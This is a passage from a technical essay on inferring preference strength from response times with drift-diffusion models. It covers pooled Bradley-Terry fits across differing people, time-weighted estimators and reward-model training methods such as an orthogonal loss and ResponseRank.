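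We would have missed this if we had looked only at the averages. She chooses A 78% of the time and takes 0.90 seconds on average, and a DDM with a drift of 0.63 and a constant barrier of 1.01 reproduces both figures exactly. Fudenberg and colleagues stress that any test based on these two averages would accept such a model, however the response times were distributed.

For several pairs, the model also predicts that the barrier is the same for every pair and that the drifts add up, so that the drift between A and C equals the drift between A and B plus the drift between B and C. The lottery ratings collected by Butler and colleagues suggest that the drifts may not add up when some options are easier to compare than others.

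The test uses decision times, so we first need to subtract non-decision time from the response times. Otherwise the test will reject the model just because nobody answers in the first few tenths of a second. With a large enough sample, it will also detect small departures from the model that hardly affect the estimates. An analyst who only needs to know which of two gaps is larger can still use a model that fails this test, provided that the times pass the more practical checks below.

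### A sequence of checks

Before collecting the main data, we should plan to randomise the order of the questions and the side of the screen on which each option appears, record each question's length and place in the session, and repeat some questions later. We should also decide in advance how to treat very long and very short response times, because if we decide after seeing the results, we can easily remove the answers that don't fit our expectations.

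We then compare the times with a measure of strength from another source. We could ask the flat-hunter for slider ratings on a different day, or vary the rent of one flat and see whether she is slowest near the rent at which her choices switch. We should compare times within one person and among questions of similar length, because a correlation across people might only show that some read faster. We should also include a few pairs in which one flat is obviously but only slightly better. If she answers these as quickly as pairs with a large difference, her speed reflects how clear the choice is, and we should leave such pairs out of the estimate.

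Next we compare the accuracy of her quick and slow answers to repeated questions, meaning how often they agree with the answer she usually gives. Equal accuracy is consistent with a constant barrier. If slow answers are less accurate, we can use the estimate with a falling barrier, although a drift that varies between occasions would look similar. If slow answers are more accurate, she may be stopping because of a deadline, and we shouldn't use her times to measure strength. Konovalov and Krajbich found a gap between 80% and 89% accuracy for gambles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large at the 5% significance level, we need roughly 250 quick answers and 250 slow ones. Few people will answer that many questions, so we may have to split each person's answers at her own median response time and then combine the results of several people.

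To test whether response times add information, we fit the same model with and without them to part of the data and compare how well the two versions predict the remaining choices. Agreement between the times and another measure isn't enough, because the times may only repeat what we already know from the choices. Some of the choices we hold back should involve pairs that the model hasn't seen, since knowing the strength of preferences should help most there. We score each version by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choices. This distinguishes predictions better than counting errors does. If one version gives 70% to the option the person chooses and the other gives it 95%, neither has made an error, but the second gets a better score.

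Finally, we shuffle each person's response times among their questions, leave the choices unchanged, and fit the model again. Shuffling preserves the person's overall speed but breaks the link between each time and its question. If the shuffled times improve the predictions as much as the real ones, the improvement does not come from preference strength. Konovalov and Krajbich ran a similar control for their method, which uses the slowest tenth of answers. When they replaced the slowest tenth with a random tenth, the estimates no longer predicted the preferences they had inferred from choices.

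We can apply this test to the flat-hunter who chose A over C and B over C 20 times each, taking 10.0 seconds in total for A and 6.7 for B. When we shuffle her times between the two questions, each total averages about 8.35 seconds, which puts both flats about 2.4 above C and removes the difference between A and B. If her times vary as much as the DDM implies, B's total would be at least 3.3 seconds lower than A's in only about 3% of shuffles, so her real times probably reflect a difference between the two questions.

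That difference could still be due to the length of the descriptions. To rule this out, we shuffle the times only among questions of similar length that she answered at a similar point in the session. The shuffled times therefore keep any link to length or practice. If the real times still predict her choices better than the shuffled ones, neither reading time nor practice can explain the improvement.

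## Pooling answers from people who differ

Suppose a housing association will build one of two designs for new flats, A or B. It wants the design with the higher average utility among its tenants, and asks each of them once which they prefer. For 70% of tenants B is slightly better, with a utility difference (A minus B) of −0.5. For the other 30% A is much better, with a difference of 2. The average is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 2 = 0.25, so the association should build A. But if everyone has a barrier of 1, A gets 27% of the choices in the first group and 98% in the second, which is 48% overall. An analyst who pools the answers and fits a Bradley-Terry model will put B ahead by 0.03.

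Collecting more answers only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong design. After 1,000 answers, A's share of 48.3% could easily be chance, but after 10,000 it is more than three standard errors below a half. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the choices alone, because they would look the same if every tenant had a utility difference of −0.03.

Dividing the sum of the choices by the sum of the decision times, as we did for one person, doesn't help either. The pooled ratio averages the tenants' drifts, weighting each tenant by the time they take. The tenants who strongly prefer A take 0.48 units of time on average and the others take 0.92, so the ratio comes to −0.04.

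### What a pooled fit ranks

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The rankings match because, when every pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting utilities make each option's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. An option with a higher utility has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins.

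If people never contradict themselves, an option's Borda count is also its average percentile across their individual rankings. A person's top option therefore gets the same score from them whether they love it or only slightly prefer it to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A model trained on all the users' pooled choices learns to leave the grant out, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

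The pooled ranking matches the average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. This assumption would be reasonable if the deviations were mostly noise, but not for the grant, where a few people differ greatly from the rest on one option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit can get the order wrong even when a majority favours the better option in every pair.

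The Borda count also depends on which alternatives happen to be in the data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people:

| Option | Utility for the first type | Utility for the second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If option 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives in the data, the pooled fit correctly ranks option 2 above option 1. If it makes up 4%, the order flips, although nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues also estimated utilities for political groups from their answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each alternative appears could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of these questions and the top option for 136.

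An analyst can at least look for disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of utilities to each option instead of a single number, and calculate how much of the variation in utility the options explain. They tried this on comparisons of chatbot answers, half of which people had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the options explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% when the two were mixed. A low figure is a sign that the pooled ranking may be misleading, but it can't be used to work out the average utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average utilities from choices alone.

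### Asking panels, or asking twice

We can get around this if we know who is answering. Shirali and colleagues consider putting each question to a panel with one member of every type and keeping only the unanimous answers. Let $d_u$ be the utility difference for type $u$ in the Bradley-Terry model. For each type, the odds of choosing A are $e^{d_u}$, so

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_u e^{d_u} = e^{\sum_u d_u}.$$

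The logarithm of this ratio is the sum of the differences, and dividing it by the panel size gives the average difference. Estimates from unanimous answers are therefore consistent, which means they converge to the truth as the data grow.

However, panels rarely agree. A panel of seven of our tenants who prefer B and three who prefer A would answer unanimously about once in 10,300 questions. Developers often train language models by adjusting them directly to fit people's choices, without first estimating a reward. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent method of this kind has to discard every question on which the panel disagrees, so it cannot use the answers efficiently.

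In a test with three simulated types of people, training on unanimous answers raised a reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. But Shirali and colleagues kept re-simulating each panel's answers until its members agreed, so this gain doesn't account for the discarded answers. As an alternative, they suggest estimating a separate reward for each type and averaging the results. This uses all the answers, but it requires knowing each person's type and having enough data on every type.

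We can learn more from two answers per person than from one. If we ask our tenants the same question twice, and they don't remember their first answer, 71% will give the same answer both times. If they all had a utility difference of −0.03, only 50% would. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers like these to estimate how much people differ and to correct the pooled fit approximately.

### Weighting each choice by its time

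In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate the average utility difference from one timed answer per person, without knowing who anyone is. They assume that everyone follows the DDM with their own drift but the same barrier $b$. They multiply each choice $z$ (+1 or −1) by a weight $w_b(t)$ that depends on the decision time, and average the products. The weight has to satisfy

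$$E[z\,w_b(t)] = v \quad\text{for every drift } v.$$

If it does, each person's answer is right on average, so the average over all people is right too, however their drifts are distributed.

For a given drift, the choice and the time are independent, and the average choice is $\tanh(bv)$. The average weight must therefore be $v/\tanh(bv)$. Echenique and colleagues prove that only one smooth function of time achieves this for every drift. Its exact formula is a ratio of two infinite series, but for quick answers it is very close to

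$$w_b(t) \approx \frac{b}{t} - \frac{1}{b}.$$

The first term is the barrier divided by the time. On its own, it would overestimate the drift, as we saw when we averaged $z/t$ for one person. The exact weight falls towards zero for slow answers. With a barrier of 1, it is 9 for a decision time of 0.1, 4 for 0.2, 1 for 0.5, 0.16 for 1 and 0.004 for 2.

For our tenants it works out like this:

| | Tenants who prefer B | Tenants who prefer A |
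|---|---|---|
| Share of tenants | 70% | 30% |
| Average choice | −0.462 | 0.964 |
| Average weight | 1.082 | 2.075 |
| Product | −0.50 | 2.00 |

Averaging the two products over the population gives 0.25, so the association would build A.

The weight depends on the barrier, which we have to estimate from the same data. Echenique and colleagues do this with the fastest responses. A person can only decide very quickly if the noise happens to push the evidence straight to a barrier. The drift has hardly any time to act, so how rare such answers are depends mainly on how far away the barrier is. To concentrate on these answers, they calculate

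$$\hat L(\lambda) = \frac1n\sum_i e^{-\lambda t_i}$$

for a large number $\lambda$, which makes the terms for slow answers negligible. As $\lambda$ grows, $-\log \hat L(\lambda)/\sqrt{2\lambda}$ approaches the barrier, but slowly. A better estimate uses two values of $\lambda$:

$$\hat b = \frac{\log\hat L(\lambda) - \log\hat L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}.$$

The subtraction cancels most of the error, which comes from a constant that depends on the spread of the drifts. With 10,000 tenants, Echenique and colleagues would set $\lambda$ to about 28. In our example, where the true barrier is 1, the first formula then gives 0.84 and the second gives 0.99, apart from sampling error.

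As we saw, their estimate of the average drift converges to the true value even when they have to estimate the barrier. They prove the same when each person's utilities are weighted sums of features, with weights that differ between people. To estimate the average weights, we treat $z\,w_b(t)$ as a noisy measurement of each person's utility difference and fit an ordinary linear regression on the differences in features.

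In their simulations, the error of the pooled Bradley-Terry fit stopped shrinking as the number of answers grew, while the timed estimate's error kept falling. The simplest simulation spreads the drifts evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, with a barrier of 1.25. By our calculation, the pooled fit there converges to 0.22 instead of the average drift of 0.25, but still favours the right option. Pooling reverses the order only when the minority's preferences are much stronger than the majority's, as in our example.

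Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on the experiment in which people chose between money now and ten dollars later. They estimated how much weight each of 98 people put on the amount and the delay, and used the average of these weights as the target. They then drew anonymous samples from the 13,793 pooled answers. With 5,000 answers, the timed estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the pooled fit. These correspond to angles of roughly 4 and 6.5 degrees.

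The improvement is small because the pooled fit was already close. The target is also open to question. It uses weights calculated from each person's choices alone, and these weights reflect the product of the drift and the barrier. Cautious people therefore count for more in the target than they would in a true average of utilities.

### What one timed answer per person costs

The weights make individual answers very noisy. In our example, the weighted choices have a standard deviation of 2.2, so even if we know the barrier, we need about 310 tenants for the estimated average of 0.25 to be two standard errors above zero. If we could observe each tenant's utility difference exactly, we would still need about 84, because tenants differ.

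When people differ only a little, this noise can outweigh the bias that the timed estimate removes. In the simulation with evenly spread drifts, we calculate that the pooled fit has a smaller expected squared error up to about 2,000 answers, even if we know the barrier. In the tenant example, the timed estimate is better after about 50 answers.

Having to estimate the barrier makes this harder because few answers are fast enough to be useful. If a tie takes one second on average, only about 50 of 10,000 tenants will answer within a tenth of a second, and $\hat L(4\lambda)$ depends almost entirely on their answers. An analyst would normally discard these answers as accidental clicks.

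The method is also very sensitive to non-decision time. If everyone spends an extra tenth of a second reading or pressing the key, the estimated barrier with 10,000 tenants is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the error grows with more people. Echenique and colleagues add a third average, $\hat L(9\lambda)$, so that they can also estimate a constant delay and correct for it. This average relies on even faster decisions, though, and only about three of our 10,000 tenants would decide quickly enough to affect it much.

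They leave open the case in which the delay varies from person to person. For long texts that take time to compare, they suggest instead adding a feature to the utility difference, which could capture a preference for shorter texts. But such a feature pushes the drift towards one option, whereas a hard-to-read text may slow people down whichever option they prefer.

The most serious problem arises when some people are more cautious than others. Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimate then converges to the lowest barrier in the population. They note that the result is still approximately right if the barriers are similar, but can be badly wrong if the barriers are not. Suppose half the tenants have a barrier of 1 and prefer B by 0.5, and half have a barrier of 2 and prefer A by 1. The average is again 0.25 in favour of A. The method uses a barrier of 1 for everyone, and the careful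 tenants rarely answer quickly enough to get much weight. Their answers average 0.14 instead of 1, so the overall estimate is −0.18, which favours B. Choices alone would give the right order, since 63% of the tenants choose A.

If the cautious tenants are in a group we can identify, such as those who answered on paper-like forms instead of a phone, we can estimate a separate barrier for each group. If we can't identify them, one answer per person is not enough to distinguish caution from weak preferences. We would have to ask each person several questions, and those answers may be enough to estimate each person's preferences individually.

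### Adapting to a new group

An average is not much use to a system meant to give each person what they prefer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* studies a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that predicts a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones. The paper proves that, for some populations, a simplified transformer trained only on choices will keep making wrong predictions about some people, however many examples it is given.

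The result applies to a network that estimates a person's weights by multiplying the average of choices and features by a fixed matrix. Suppose there is one feature, the options always differ by one unit of it, and the barrier is 1/2. Someone with a weight of 1 has an average choice of 0.46, and someone with a weight of 4 has an average of 0.96. A multiplier that gives the correct weight for the first person gives 2.1 for the second. With enough data, logistic regression would recover both weights from choices alone, so the theorem shows a limit of this kind of network rather than a limit on what choices can reveal about a new person's preferences.

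Response times remove the obstacle because the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the utility difference. The ratios for these two people are 2 and 8, so one multiplier works for both. To get reliable ratios, the paper assumes that several people with identical preferences answer every question, and averages their choices and times before dividing. We therefore need to know which people have the same preferences, which the method for anonymous tenants doesn't require. The error disappears only as both the number of questions and the number of people per group grow.

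In simulations, the paper tested the simplified network and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on people like those in the training data and on people with different preferences:

| Network and data | Accuracy, familiar preferences | Accuracy, new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified network, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Simplified network, choices and times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
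| GPT-2, choices and times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Response times helped a great deal with new preferences but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar ones. A network trained on data from similar people can apparently do well without response times.

The gains were smaller with real people. In the earlier experiment with gambles over foods, GPT-2 predicted new participants' choices with 63.1% accuracy after 16 examples, and 70.5% when it also had response times. After four examples, the figures were 58.1% and 60.5%. The options' features came from participants' own ratings of how much they liked the foods. Prediction would be harder for a system that had to infer those tastes from scratch.

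### Comparing utilities between people

Even with a perfect estimate of the average drift, the association can tell which design to build only if a drift of 2 represents the same utility difference for every tenant. In the DDM, we set the noise to 1, so we measure both the drift and the barrier relative to each person's noise. Someone with half the noise, half the barrier and half the utility difference would produce the same choices and times. Suppose the tenants who prefer A are like this, perhaps because they find floor plans easy to read. Their real utility difference is then 1 instead of 2, the average is −0.05, and B is the better design. We couldn't distinguish the two cases from choices and times, however much data we collected.

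Echenique and colleagues present response times as a way around Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. They cite d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), who show that averaging utilities becomes possible once we can compare utilities between people, and they use response times to measure the intensity of each preference. I think this claims too much, because response times can tell us the relative strength of one person's preferences, but the comparison between people comes from assuming that everyone has the same noise. For example, a tenant who would lose a ground-floor flat that she needs for her wheelchair may hesitate over the plans for a long time, while a tenant who dislikes the colour of the kitchen answers at once.

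There is still a good case for averaging. Choices don't determine the zero point of each person's utilities, and a rule that helps whoever is worst off gives different answers depending on where we set it. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted average is the only kind of rule whose ranking doesn't depend on these zero points. Counting everyone equally is the natural choice, but they note that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They regard the choice of weights as a social question as well as a technical one.

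Giving strong preferences more influence would also help the students who need the Pell Grant. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and note that people may gain from misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. Misreporting could gain them much more with timed answers. If 3% of respondents always clicked B after a tenth of a second, each of their answers would have a weight of 9, and the estimate for our original tenants would fall from 0.25 to about −0.03. In a count of choices, the same people could reduce A's share by at most three percentage points.

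The association could avoid some of these problems by using response times only to compare answers from the same person, as some reward models do. That would show which of a tenant's preferences are strongest, but not whether they should outweigh a neighbour's. To judge that, the association would do better to ask tenants how each design would change their lives, and then decide openly how much weight to give those with the most to lose.

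## Training reward models on preference strength

A reward model for text or images takes a request and a possible answer and returns a single number, the answer's utility. Developers use that number to train chatbots and image generators, so errors in it carry over into the finished system. They usually fit the reward model to choices alone, and they have only one choice for most pairs of answers.

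### Fitting scores to single choices

The standard method treats the network's scores as utilities in the Bradley-Terry model. If the network scores one answer at 1.2 and another at 0.7, the model gives a 62% probability that an annotator will choose the first. If she does, training widens the gap between the scores in proportion to the 38% probability the model gave the other answer. If the gap were already 3, the same label would have about an eighth of the effect.

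If we trained a reward model on a single labeled pair, the two scores would keep moving apart throughout training. Gaps stay finite because similar pairs get conflicting labels. If annotators choose the shorter answer for 700 out of 1,000 different requests, and length is the only difference the network can detect between the answers, the gap will settle at 0.85, the natural logarithm of 7/3. A reward model can therefore learn something about preference strength from choices, but only if the network treats the right pairs as similar. *ResponseRank* adds that data comparing poems only with poems and code only with code give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

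### What one label is worth

People often disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model wrote both answers, but it had access to personal details supplied by the participant for only one of them. Participants could rate one answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 pairs (68%).

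If each verdict is wrong with probability $p$, independently and equally often in both directions, two verdicts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.68.$$

This gives $p = 0.2$. By the entropy formula we used for noisy sorting, a label with a 20% error rate carries 0.28 bits. The same calculation for each strength label gives:

| First verdict | Same answer favoured again | Implied error rate | Bits per label | Implied utility difference |
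|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 29% | 0.13 | 0.9 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 15% | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Either | 51 of 75 | 20% | 0.28 | 1.4 |

These figures are rough. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 57% to 78%, which would put the information between 0.10 and 0.45 bits. The range is wider than that because the comparisons came from only ten participants. In some of the mismatches, the participant may have answered "about the same" the second time, which is a milder change of mind than a reversal. But participants who remembered their earlier answers would look more consistent than they are.

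The study used only the "much better" labels for its reward model, 291 of 673, because agreement was lower on slight preferences. This makes sense for testing, since a model shouldn't be penalized for failing to predict a near coin toss. For training, it discards nearly a third of the information, if the estimates in the table are right. The remaining labels carry about 110 bits, which may be enough for the study's small model, with 12 weights on features such as the relevance of personal details. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people who were not in its training data, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge directly. With a 15% error rate in the labels, even someone who knew every participant's settled preference would score only about 85%.

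### A loss that tolerates poor estimates of time

With so little information in each choice, response times would be a cheap addition. Dividing the average choice by the average decision time gives the reward difference in a drift-diffusion model (DDM) with a barrier of 1. But when annotators see each pair only once, there is nothing to average. One way round this is to train a second network that predicts the average decision time $\hat t$ for each pair. With the choice $Y$ coded as +1 or −1 and the reward difference written as $r$, we could then minimise the average of

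$$(Y-r\,\hat t)^2.$$

For any pair, the best reward difference $r$ is the average choice divided by the estimated time $\hat t$. If a network overestimates the time by 20%, the reward difference comes out 17% too small. Such errors are likely because individual decision times vary widely. Sawarni and colleagues add that the average time is a curved function of the features even when the reward is a weighted sum of them, so the time can be harder to learn than the reward.

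Their remedy uses a rough estimate of the reward difference, $\tilde r$, which we can get from the choices alone. With $T$ for the recorded decision time, they minimise the average of

$$\big(Y-(T-\hat t)\,\tilde r-r\,\hat t\big)^2.$$

If $\hat t$ is too high, the recorded times fall short of it on average, and the middle term makes up for most of the error. Write $\delta$ for the relative error in the estimated time and $\epsilon$ for the relative error in the rough reward. The best $r$ is then the true difference multiplied by

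$$1+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1+\delta}.$$

The errors enter only as a product, so either one does no harm if the other is zero. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal. For a true difference of 2, the two methods give:

| Estimated time | Rough reward | Plain loss | Orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 30% too low | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 20% too high | Exact | 1.67 | 2.00 |
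| 20% too high | 30% too low | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| 20% too low | 30% too low | 2.50 | 2.15 |

The product also explains the guarantee that Sawarni and colleagues prove for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If both errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of answers, their product shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. It then becomes negligible next to the ordinary sampling error, and the estimate is as good as if we had known the average times. For neural networks, they prove bounds in which errors in the estimated times again matter only at a higher order. Their bounds shrink faster when the rough estimates and the final reward come from separate parts of the data.

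With this loss, a mistake in the non-decision time has a first-order effect, not the second-order one that Sawarni and colleagues state. If we subtract 0.1 too little from every response time, the recorded times are 0.1 too long, and so are the predictions of the network we train on them. The recorded times minus the predictions still average zero, so the middle term doesn't correct the error. At a true difference of 2, the average decision time is 0.48 and the estimate falls to 1.66, as it would with the plain loss.

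### How much the times save

Sawarni and colleagues say that the error of choice-only fitting grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows only polynomially. We saw the same contrast for a single utility difference. This contrast is a worst case for a reward model, because randomly drawn pairs usually include some near-ties, where choices are still informative.

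For a model with a single feature and reward differences spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the table shows how many answers we need to estimate the feature's weight with a standard error of 5%. It includes the quadratic loss from Echenique and colleagues, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood in the DDM and doesn't require an estimate of the average time.

| Largest reward difference | Choices alone | Orthogonal loss | Quadratic loss |
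|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,010 | 1,430 | 1,420 |
| 3 | 1,580 | 320 | 290 |
| 10 | 4,860 | 110 | 80 |

If every pair differed by 10, choices alone would require nearly half a billion answers. With the even spread, the number needed eventually grows in proportion to the rewards. In the last row, the factor of 44 between the first two methods is still a large saving, but it depends on rewards that large.

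For reward models that are weighted sums of features, the orthogonal loss with large samples never gives estimates with a larger variance than choices alone. As we saw, the ratio regression proposed by Li and colleagues can do worse than choices alone. In the same example, with A and B tied and both 3 above C, the orthogonal loss would need 23 answers to each question, compared with 22 for maximum likelihood and 25 for choices alone. It needs more than maximum likelihood because it weights each pair by the square of its average response time, whereas the information in an answer is proportional to the time itself.

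The orthogonal loss may still be the safer choice for a large network. For a single answer after 0.1 units of time, the quadratic loss is smallest at a reward difference of 10, so a flexible network may learn extreme values. If the true difference is 2 and the estimates of the average time and the rough reward are accurate, the orthogonal loss for the same answer is smallest at 3.7. Sawarni and colleagues compare their method only with the plain loss and with choices alone, so their experiments don't show whether it is safer than the quadratic loss.

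### Experiments with simulated response times

In one of those experiments, Sawarni and colleagues generated 2,000 choices and response times from a DDM whose reward was a random neural network. They varied the barrier and used a version of the loss that doesn't require knowing it. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated reward and the regret, which is the reward lost by always taking the option that the model scores higher:

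| Barrier | Error, choices | Error, plain loss | Error, orthogonal loss | Regret, choices | Regret, plain loss | Regret, orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

At the highest barrier, the orthogonal loss halves the error of choice-only fitting and reduces regret by 18%. Compared with the plain loss, it reduces the error by 23% and regret by under 3%. The correction mainly improves the estimated gaps between options and seldom changes which option ranks higher.

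When the reward was a weighted sum of 5 or 10 features, the error of choice-only fitting rose quickly as the weights grew, and the orthogonal loss did best throughout. The image experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples, each with a prompt, two generated images and a person's choice between them. Sawarni and colleagues replaced those choices with simulated ones. They took the scores of PickScore, an existing reward model for images, as the true rewards and simulated both choices and response times from a DDM. They then trained a new network to recover the scores from numerical summaries of each image and its prompt. They repeated the training three times for each sample size, and in their plots the orthogonal loss has lower error and regret than either alternative.

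All of these results use response times simulated with the DDM. They show that the method recovers complicated rewards from such data, but not how well it would work with people, who spend time reading, get distracted and differ in caution.

### Sorting comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* drops the DDM and uses only the order of the response times. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to assign larger reward gaps to the faster ones. Because it never compares one annotator's times with another's, an annotator who reads slowly doesn't distort the training. We can divide the comparisons further, for example by text length, and the paper calls each group a stratum.

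Within a stratum, the model's gap $s$ for a comparison is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. At the bottom of the list comes an anchor, an artificial entry with a gap of zero. The method then uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings by picking the top entry, then the next from those that remain, and so on. For gaps $s_1,\dots,s_k$ in order of speed, the probability of the ranking is

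$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{i\ge j}e^{s_i}}.$$

The 1 in each denominator is the anchor. Suppose an annotator made three choices in 4, 7 and 12 seconds, and the model currently gives them gaps of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The ranking has a probability of 10.8%. Swapping the first two gaps, so that the fastest choice has the largest gap, would raise the probability to 14.3%, and training moves the gaps in that direction. A negative gap would put a comparison below the anchor, so the same formula also teaches the model which answer the annotator chose. If a stratum has only one comparison, the formula is exactly Bradley-Terry, so a developer can mix timed and untimed labels.

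The ranking formula treats response times as more reliable than they are. In a DDM with a barrier of 1, an answer at a drift of 2 is faster than an answer to a tie only 73% of the time. That drift is a difference of 4 on the Bradley-Terry scale, for which the formula gives a 98% probability of the right order.

The paper introduces the Pearson distance correlation to measure how well a model has learned the gaps between utilities. This is the correlation between the absolute values of the true and predicted utility differences over many pairs. Our first flat-hunter's answers were consistent with both 3, 1, 0 and 1.25, 1, 0. These two scales put the flats in the same order, but their distance correlation over the three pairs is only 0.24. Adding a constant to all the utilities on a scale, or changing their unit, doesn't affect the correlation.

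The paper sets too low a threshold when it treats any correlation clearly above zero as a sign that a model has learned distances. A model can score well just by getting the order right, because options far apart in rank also tend to be far apart in utility. For example, a scale of 2, 1, 0 only gives the order of three options, but the distances between its values have a correlation of 0.87 with the distances on a scale of 3, 1, 0.

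### Results with simulated annotators

The first tests of *ResponseRank* used 50 comparisons divided among five simulated annotators who worked at very different speeds. The utilities came from a random neural network with 20 inputs. The table shows accuracy on new choices, with the distance correlation in brackets, averaged over 100 runs:

| Simulated times | Choices alone | Ranked within each annotator | Ranked across annotators | Shuffled times |
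|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% (0.53) | 82.1% (0.67) | 73.3% (0.42) | 69.0% (0.27) |
| Random variation around a decreasing curve | 76.9% (0.53) | 80.8% (0.68) | 71.0% (0.38) | 67.3% (0.26) |
| DDM | 76.3% (0.50) | 77.7% (0.56) | 69.9% (0.33) | 67.2% (0.23) |

Ranking within each annotator needed 61% to 83% of the data to match the performance of choices alone, or about 31 to 42 comparisons instead of 50. The reduction was smallest with response times from the DDM, the most realistic source here.

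The paper describes the method as robust because the model still learned something from shuffled response times, but it scored 9 or 10 points lower than it would have without any times. Ranking all the annotators' times together also did worse than ignoring the times, though the paper's text says it did slightly better.

Another method in the paper predicts response times directly from the gaps with a fixed formula. When all annotators worked at the same speed and the formula was exactly right, this method was slightly more accurate than ranking, at 83.2% against 81.5% in the noiseless case. When speeds varied, its accuracy fell to 64.2%.

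### Recorded times on chatbot answers

*ResponseRank* then used MultiPref, a data set in which 227 people compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Each pair has four annotations, each with a choice, a rating of the preference as "slight" or "clear", and the total time spent. For every training pair, the experiment drew one of the four choices at random and discarded ties, which left about 5,800 choices. If they are as noisy as the repeated verdicts about memory, they carry about 1,600 bits of information. The reward model starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose 8 billion parameters were trained on other text, so these choices can only adjust what the model has already learned.

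The table shows the average score over 30 training runs on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models:

| Strength signal | Labels needed per pair | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 1 | 52.6% |
| Random rankings | 1 | 47.7% |
| Recorded time | 1 | 47.2% |
| "Slight" or "clear" | 1 | 53.2% |
| Agreement among annotators | 4 | 55.6% |

Training with recorded response times did no better than training with random rankings, and over five points worse than leaving preference strength out. The paper used agreement among the four annotators as a stand-in for strength, and found a rank correlation of only −0.08 between an annotator's time and the strength of the preference. If the data are roughly normal, the quicker of two comparisons by the same person reflected the stronger preference about 53% of the time. Time correlated much more strongly with text length, at 0.47.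 Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation with strength to −0.05, so part of it was due to length, since people agreed slightly less about long answers.

MultiPref timed everything an annotator did for a pair, including reading both answers, rating their helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and writing a justification, which could hide a real link between decision time and preference strength. If the time for all of this had a standard deviation of 20 seconds and decision time had one of 3 seconds, a correlation of −0.5 between decision time and strength would shrink to −0.07 between total time and strength. Hesitation over chatbot answers may therefore still be informative despite this result, but a developer can't extract it from total times like these.

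Annotator agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. With it, the model matched the final Bradley-Terry score using about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needs four annotators, so a developer who had to pay for them would buy 2.8 times as many labels for the same score. Agreement also measures how many people share a preference, not how strongly each person holds it.

Using the agreement scores as target probabilities for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss raised the score by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Training on rankings raised it more but was more sensitive to errors in the agreement scores. When the experimenters shuffled half of the agreement scores, training on full rankings of up to five comparisons did worse than ignoring strength, while training on rankings of two was much less affected. They had used rankings of two for the recorded times for this reason, but this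 was not enough.

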